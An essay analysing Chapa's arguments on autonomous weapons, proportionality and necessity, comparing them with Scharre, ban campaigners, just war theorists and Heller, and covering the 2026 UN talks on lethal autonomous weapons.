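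Suppose a commander has good reason to believe that plan A will kill ten civilians and plan B a hundred. The objective justifies ten deaths but not a hundred, so the commander chooses A. But A kills a hundred people, and B would have killed ten. The choice was permissible given the evidence, even though it was impermissible given the facts. Nobody could fairly blame the commander, but ninety more people died than would have under plan B. Chapa argues that the military therefore has a duty, long before the decision, to bring commanders' expectations closer to what will happen.

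Chapa doesn't think uncertainty alone rules a weapon out. He illustrates this with "circular error probable", the radius of a circle within which half of a weapon's bombs will land. It was roughly 1,200 feet for American bombers in the Second World War, and laser guidance had cut it to about 25 feet by the Vietnam War. Commanders applied the proportionality rule throughout, although half the bombs still fell outside the circle.

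Deep learning adds a different kind of uncertainty, because a neural network makes predictions about new data from patterns it learned in training, and neither its developers nor its users can foresee exactly what it will produce. Chapa thinks users need some knowledge of how such a tool works inside, because practice with it doesn't teach them when it will fail. A commander, by contrast, can fire a laser-guided missile without understanding optics. Chapa also wants the systems to be more explainable, but leaves that subject to others.

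The comparison with bombs makes AI look more predictable than it is. Testers can measure how bombs scatter and expect roughly the same pattern when they are used. A network trained only on images of tanks in summer may fail to recognize most tanks in snow, so its average test score can be a poor guide to how it will perform in a particular battle. This strengthens Chapa's case for educating commanders, but it also shows how much they would need to know.

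Officers also need a chance to apply what they have learned. The paper deals mainly with tools that inform a commander's decision, where a well-trained officer can question an odd result. Horowitz has a similar concern. Schneider introduces their interview by saying that the real risks have less to do with killer drones than with "generals over-trusting their dashboards". With an autonomous weapon, the officer must apply that training before launch. The Patriot crew had only a minute, which was too short to learn about classification errors, though better training beforehand might have made them doubt what they saw.

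### Necessary for what?

Chapa discussed necessity at the end of his talk. He imagined two ways to kill a very important target, one that would also kill one civilian and another that would kill two. Both might pass the proportionality test, but necessity requires the commander to choose the attack that kills only one civilian.

He then applies it to the case for buying autonomous weapons. Their supporters often say that the United States needs them to deter China and, if deterrence fails, to defeat it. Chapa asks, "necessary for what?" An argument about China doesn't justify using the same weapons in low-intensity wars in the Middle East or Africa. He wants the United States to limit them to the setting for which they were necessary.

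This doesn't follow from the example of the two attacks, where necessity depends on how much harm each available option would do. If an autonomous weapon would kill fewer civilians in Somalia than a crewed aircraft, the least-harm rule favours the autonomous weapon, whatever the Pentagon's reason for buying it.

Chapa supplied the missing premise in a legal argument he published that autumn. Systems based on deep learning may do unexpected harm even after performing well in tests. A country may have to accept that risk against an enemy whose own weapons act too fast for people to keep up, but it doesn't have to against a weaker enemy, so any suffering that results in that case is unnecessary. This is a reasonable presumption about a new and poorly understood weapon, but it should lapse if good evidence shows that the weapon does less harm than the alternatives.

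In the talk, Chapa mentions only "self-discipline" as a way to enforce this restraint, and he admits that it won't be easy. His legal argument includes a firmer one. Lawyers already review new weapons before the US military adopts them, and he would have these reviews approve AI targeting only for use against sufficiently capable adversaries. At present the reviews consider how forces will use a weapon but not whom they will use it against.

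He compares this with nuclear weapons, which states reserve for the gravest emergencies. The comparison isn't very reassuring, because nuclear states are restrained partly by fear of retaliation and the scale of destruction, and neither would deter a commander from sending a cheap drone after a single truck.

The 2023 directive offers a partial check that Chapa doesn't mention. Moving a weapon from the Pacific to the Sahel might change its operating environment enough to require new senior reviews. But officials could approve the move, and the directive doesn't require them to ask whether the weapon is necessary there. Congress could attach a limit to its funding, which would bind commanders more tightly than self-discipline.

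The history of drones gives little reason to rely on restraint in using autonomous weapons. In his 2021 chapter for E-International Relations, Chapa notes a concern that the "moral hazard" of drones tempts governments to strike outside areas of active hostilities, in countries such as Yemen and Somalia. A commander in a small war, with soldiers in danger and autonomous weapons in storage, would similarly be tempted to use the weapons.

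### Does this fit his defence of drones?

Chapa defended drones partly because their crews can watch a target and hold their fire. An autonomous weapon removes that last chance to reconsider. He doesn't address this tension in the 2024 essay or talk, so the two readings below are interpretations of his work.

On the more favourable reading, Chapa has consistently held that human judgment matters most where the context is rich. The crews' best stories, like that of the children at the culvert, concern people on the ground. A pilot who fires an AMRAAM at a distant fighter sees nothing comparable and has little left to judge after launch. The talk also contains an answer to the question he left open in 2021, which was where militaries should preserve human judgment. They should preserve it in cases like the fishing boats and the schoolyard.

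On the less favourable reading, Chapa is giving up the merit he claimed for drones. In a passage of his 2022 book that Kuennen quotes, he imagines bomber crews firing AI-enabled cruise missiles from a distance and fighter pilots staying back while "swarms of autonomous loyal wingmen" do the fighting. Those crews would resemble the naval officer who launched Tomahawks at Khost in 1998, whom Chapa contrasted with drone crews.

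The first reading fits his writing better. Chapa said that drones keep human judgment close to the battlefield and that critics had overlooked this, but he never said that every weapon must do the same. He doesn't condemn the Khost strike for lacking such judgment either. In the proportionality paper, he is willing to suppose that the strike would have been proportionate if the intelligence had been right. His two positions are therefore consistent, but his defence of drones doesn't extend to autonomous weapons. They need their own defence, based on how well they perform where militaries use them.

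The favourable reading also depends on knowing in advance where there is little context, and a sparse display doesn't prove that there is little to judge. The crew of the Vincennes saw flight 655 as a moving symbol and a few numbers. The context that mattered was in a timetable and on a map, and it was easy to miss because so little of it appeared on the screen.

Bringing people in for the hard cases also has a practical problem. Someone who examines a suspicious fishing boat remotely and decides whether to attack would be doing much the same job as a Reaper crew, and would need a communications link that China would try to jam. People may therefore be unable to reach autonomous weapons in the war that Chapa thinks could justify using them. A cautious designer could make a weapon leave fishing boats alone whenever it loses contact, but a commander who believed those boats were guiding missiles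 towards an American carrier would be under great pressure to remove that restriction.

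## How Scharre, ban campaigners and just war theorists differ from him

Chapa draws few of these comparisons himself. In the 2024 talk he placed himself between two extreme views of military AI but named nobody who holds either. He has answered Rob Sparrow by name, but about drone crews, not autonomous weapons. The comparisons below are therefore interpretations, and they use two of his scenarios, air combat between capable militaries and a tank near a school.

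### Scharre on information, time and speed

Paul Scharre comes closest to Chapa. CNAS's *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) sets out his core position, which has three conditions. First, people must know enough about the weapon, the targets and the particular context, and have enough time, to make an informed decision that an attack is lawful. Second, they must be able to decide when the weapon is no longer appropriate and the attacks should stop. Third, militaries must limit a weapon's autonomy so that a failure does not become a catastrophe. Scharre does not ask anyone to watch the weapon in real time, since many cruise missiles operate without such monitoring. A commander could meet the second condition in advance, for example by making the weapon stop after an hour or at the edge of a marked area.

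A commander could satisfy Scharre by releasing autonomous fighters over a fixed area for an hour when she knows there is no civilian air traffic. In the case of the tank beside the school, his test depends more on what the commander knows than on what the weapon can recognise. She can make an informed decision if she knows about this tank and knows that the school is empty at night, but not if she sends a weapon to hunt for tanks across a whole town, because she doesn't know which of them are beside schools.

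Chapa would probably reach the same results. The two men differ more over accidents. In his scenarios, Chapa takes one engagement at a time and asks whether a machine could obey the rules in it, while Scharre also asks how much damage a faulty machine could do before anyone stopped it. If one fighter's software mistakes a friendly aircraft for an enemy, it may kill one crew, but a hundred fighters with the same software could repeat the mistake across the whole battle.

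In his March 2026 essay for CNAS, Scharre adds that after a Patriot battery shot down the second friendly aircraft in 2003, the US military effectively took the system offline for the rest of the invasion, so the accidents also deprived American forces of a defence. He also contrasts two cyber weapons. Stuxnet spread far beyond the Iranian centrifuges it was meant for and infected computers in 150 countries, but its safeguards prevented collateral damage. The Russian worm NotPetya had no such safeguards and did $10 billion of damage. The lesson for autonomous weapons is that designers should try to prevent a weapon from getting out of control, but also plan for it happening.

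Scharre expects swarms of drones to overwhelm human defenders, who will respond with more autonomy of their own. People will then be unable to supervise everything the machines do and "will be forced to trust the AI system". Chapa was less worried when a student asked him whether AI might change the nature of war. He said that only removing people entirely could come close to doing that, and that he could not imagine it happening. He expected each side's advances to offset the other's, as in Ukraine. But the problem Scharre describes can arise while people are still in charge. The crew that shot down the Tornado were in charge but had only about a minute to decide.

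Scharre also worries that an enemy could poison the data a system learns from, or plant false data where it will operate. Chapa's easy case depends on the sky containing only a few kinds of objects, and a capable enemy would try to make it appear to contain more.

Speed can undermine human judgment even when people approve every strike. According to CNAS's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), the US military struck more than 13,000 targets in its war on Iran and used AI to help prioritize targets and assemble strike packages. Someone approving targets at that pace may not have the time that Scharre's first condition requires.

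Scharre does not think autonomy is inherently unethical, and he wants the Pentagon to adopt AI faster. But in CNAS's *Human judgment and lethal decision-making in war* (2018), he asks which decisions would require human judgment even if we had "all the technology in the world". In the air battle, perfect identification would leave people little to decide beyond whether to fight it. At the school, a perfect sensor could show that destroying the tank would kill four children, but not whether the tank was worth their lives. Chapa asked his audience what technology could do now or soon, so it's unclear from his scenarios whether he would always want a person to make the decision at the school.

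### What the campaigners want to prohibit

Human Rights Watch co-founded Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of 270 groups. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, argues that autonomous weapons would violate human dignity and human rights, including the rights to life and remedy.

Human Rights Watch argues in part that machines lack the judgment to weigh proportionality. It bases this on the limits of present technology and on a prediction that machines will never read human situations as well as people do. Many of its examples come from policing, where an officer has to interpret a face or a tone of voice, so they are weak evidence about fighters and tanks. The objection is stronger in the school case, where the difficulty is weighing children's lives against a military gain.

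The dignity argument applies even to an air battle with no bystanders. Human Rights Watch holds that a machine cannot understand the value of the life it takes, and that its algorithms reduce people to data points. Sparrow makes a similar point more sharply, arguing that when a machine launches an attack, no one decides whether its target should live or die. Chapa's two tests for the air battle, discrimination and proportionality, protect bystanders, but the dignity argument also covers the enemy pilot, whom his scenario leaves out.

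The dignity objection has more force against a machine that picks out individual people by their body heat or shape than against autonomous fighters. A pilot who fires an AMRAAM at a radar track also knows the enemy only as data. A commander who releases autonomous fighters against an air force has decided that some of its pilots may die, but not which ones, much as an artillery officer does.

A "ban" could be total or partial. A total ban on weapons that meet the American definition would outlaw Chapa's autonomous fighter, the tank hunter and the Phalanx. The treaty Human Rights Watch proposes would cover all such weapons but prohibit only those that by their nature operate without meaningful human control and those that target people. It would regulate the rest, for instance by requiring operators to understand the system and by limiting where, for how long and against what it can operate.

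Under this two-part treaty, a fighter that recognises military aircraft might be legal within a limited area, depending on whether "targeting people" included targeting an aircraft with a pilot inside. A weapon that roamed a town looking for tanks would be much harder to defend, because nobody would control what happened around each tank.

These campaigners want a treaty that would bind America's rivals too, so they don't fit Chapa's description of people who would cede military AI to those rivals. The better objection to their plan is that the rivals may refuse to join.

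### A standard that varies with the weapon

Two Italian scholars, Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, have worked out in detail what meaningful human control could require. They argue that a person should catch failures that the machine's own safeguards miss, be someone a court can hold responsible, and ensure that a moral agent makes life-and-death decisions. How much control these three roles require depends on the weapon's task, its setting and how it works. They use five levels of control, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

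| Level | What the person does | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selects the target and starts the attack | Does not select targets |
| 2 | Chooses which target to attack | Suggests targets |
| 3 | Approves or rejects each attack | Selects targets |
| 4 | Supervises and can abort an attack | Selects and attacks targets |
| 5 | Sets the goals beforehand | Selects and attacks targets without further human involvement |

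Under the proposal, levels 1 and 2 are the default, and states could agree on exceptions in the form of "if-then" rules. For example, level 4 might be enough if a weapon only defends against incoming equipment in a predictable setting. For targets with people inside, the limit would be level 3, and only where civilians are absent, such as deserts or the high seas. At level 3, the person who approves the attack can check whether anyone has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. Loitering, swarming and learned behaviour are reasons to keep to levels 1 and 2. Level 5 is unacceptable unless the limits on time and space are so tight that each targeting decision can still be traced to a person.

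Chapa agrees with Amoroso and Tamburrini about the AMRAAM, which is at level 1 because the pilot has already selected the target. They would also all keep people closely involved with the fishing boats and the tank near a school. They disagree about crewed fighters and warships far from civilians. Chapa would consider letting a machine choose among them, while Amoroso and Tamburrini would normally want a person to approve each attack.

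They are cautious partly because of how machines fail. Researchers have tricked image classifiers into labeling a turtle as a rifle, a mistake few people would make. A weapon could make fewer errors than soldiers overall and still make some terrible ones that a soldier would have caught. That is a good reason to have a person check the easy cases, provided that the person can see more than the machine's conclusion.

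The drawback is that a level 3 weapon could not attack if an enemy such as China jammed its communications link. States could agree on another exception for such a war, but they haven't yet agreed even to negotiate a treaty.

### The UN talks after November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that 128 countries have ratified. They decide by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted treaty negotiations to start by 2026. Before the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting them. Halfway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

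The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the wording weakened during the last night. At about two in the morning, the draft still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

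Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and bases part of his account on hallway conversations. He blames both the United States and Russia. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and urged countries to start work the following Monday (Jamaica Gleaner, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots, no firm commitment*, 2026). States now have a task and a date, but Russia and the United States can each still veto a binding text in 2028.

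Løvold concludes that supporters will have to pursue a treaty outside the convention, and Human Rights Watch had already recommended a forum that decides by voting. States adopted the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines this way, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might stigmatise them, but it would leave the countries in Chapa's air battle free to use them.

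### Who is responsible for the deaths

Human Rights Watch also objects that nobody would be accountable. Prosecutors would struggle to convict an operator for the unpredictable actions of a machine he could not understand, and victims would face legal obstacles in suing its developers.

Sparrow made the moral version of this argument in his 2007 article "Killer Robots". He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, and asked whom we could fairly blame. The programmers may have warned that the machine could choose badly, and they don't control what it learns later. The commander sent it but didn't determine its choice. Nobody can meaningfully punish the machine, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for its deaths, so he concluded that using such a machine would be wrong.

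The philosopher Susanne Burri replies that a conscientious commander would use an autonomous weapon only where she could identify conditions that make the killing permissible, and that she would be responsible for what followed if she used it anywhere else. Chapa's advice to begin where the just war rules are easiest to meet would fit Burri's view well. In *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (Providence, 2024), he also points out that under the Pentagon's directive the people who authorise or use these weapons remain responsible for obeying the law of war.

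The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich proposes a test of whether a commander has enough control to be responsible for an outcome. There must be an order she could give that would lead to the outcome in all relevantly similar situations, and the outcome must not occur in those situations if she doesn't give it. She might meet this test in closed airspace, where little can change, but she might not in a town, where the target tank may move or children may arrive after she launches the weapon.

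Blame is fairly easy to assign at the school, because a commander who sends an unsupervised tank hunter into a town is reckless. The gap is more likely to occur in Chapa's easy case. If a commander has closed the airspace, used a well-tested weapon and checked everything she could, and the weapon still destroys an airliner, she may have done nothing wrong. That looks more like an ordinary malfunction than a special problem with autonomy, and a state can pay compensation for a malfunction without convicting anyone. Keeping people in charge doesn't guarantee accountability either. People made every decision before the Kabul strike in 2021, and the Air Force's inspector general found no violation of law.

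### Practical wisdom and rules

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser raised two deeper objections in 2015. Like Chapa, Strawser had defended drones before he wrote about autonomous weapons. He had argued that militaries have a duty to use drones when they can protect their pilots without losing effectiveness.

They first argue that nobody can reduce moral judgment to a list of rules. They say it takes abilities that machines cannot have even in principle, such as moral imagination or perceiving that a fact matters morally. At the school, no formula would convert a tank and four children into a common unit. Today's neural networks learn from examples without anyone writing such a formula, so the argument now depends mostly on the claim about abilities. A network could learn to imitate officers' past decisions about schools without grasping why a child's death matters.

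Chapa's idea of phronetic distance seems to commit him to a similar view. He told an audience in 2024 that he is "fairly Aristotelian" about virtue. Aristotle thought that general rules do not cover every case in ethics and that people must look at what suits the occasion, as doctors and navigators do. If judging the school requires phronesis in this sense, no set of rules can replace the person who judges it.

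That doesn't commit Chapa to keeping people in every engagement. He can say that telling a fighter from an airliner takes technical skill, not practical wisdom. He also needn't accept that machines could never acquire practical wisdom. He speaks of placing autonomy and human judgment so as to "maximize the performance of that team", which suggests that he would give a machine more to do if it performed better. These two views would conflict only if a machine someday made better decisions about schools than officers do. He would then have an Aristotelian reason to keep the officer, but no reason based on performance.

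Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's second argument is that a machine would not act for the right reasons, even if its decisions matched a good person's. They compare it to a racist who enlists in a just war because he wants to kill members of the enemy's ethnic group. He may shoot only legitimate targets, but something is still wrong with his killing. This objection applies to the fighter aircraft in the empty sky as well as the tank. However, it shows only that killing by machine is worse in one respect, and saving many lives could outweigh that. Chapa could also answer that a weapon is a tool, and that the reasons of the commander who sends it are the ones that matter.

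### Heller's case for comparing results

Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer, would permit an autonomous weapon in a given combat situation only if the state that wants to use it shows that it can comply with the law of war there at least as well as human soldiers (Heller 2025, *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*). He expects machines to meet this test fairly soon in the air and at sea, but thinks they may take decades to meet it in dense cities, or may never do so. Chapa orders his scenarios in a similar way. But Heller gives human judgment no value apart from its results, so he would let a machine that passed his test at the school strike there.

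Heller argues that the law mostly relies on things an observer can see. Soldiers are lawful targets because of their uniforms, whatever they intend, and someone surrenders by raising their hands or a white flag. A machine could learn to recognise such signs, including on a crippled warship. He accepts that people are still needed in some cases, such as when two boys are playing with toy guns.

Schwarz and Renic (2025) object that the data behind these weapons is often limited or inappropriate, and that machines have no conception of the value of life. Bo (2025), in *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, doubts that test results can predict how a system will behave in new circumstances, and argues that obeying the law takes more than recognising objects. Heller replies to these critics that soldiers also carry biases into situations they never trained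 for, and that no exercise can reproduce the fear of death. He asks what the moral argument against using machines is if they would kill fewer civilians.

His answer works better for the air battle than for the school. Testers can score whether a machine correctly identifies an aircraft as military, but proportionality doesn't divide cases into visible categories. To show that a machine weighs a tank against children "at least as well" as an officer, someone would first have to say which decisions were correct, and conscientious officers disagree about that.

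Bo raises a more practical problem, the lack of statistics on human targeting errors. Heller points to psychological experiments and to records of how accurately soldiers shoot, but neither shows how often a trained crew misreads a scene like the one in Uruzgan. Bo also notes that decision-support software matches sensor data to target profiles much as an autonomous weapon does, up to the point where force is used. So the useful comparison is often between different combinations of people and machines, which is also how Chapa framed the question in his talk. To compare them, militaries would need to record how often each combination is wrong, including in strikes that nobody questioned.
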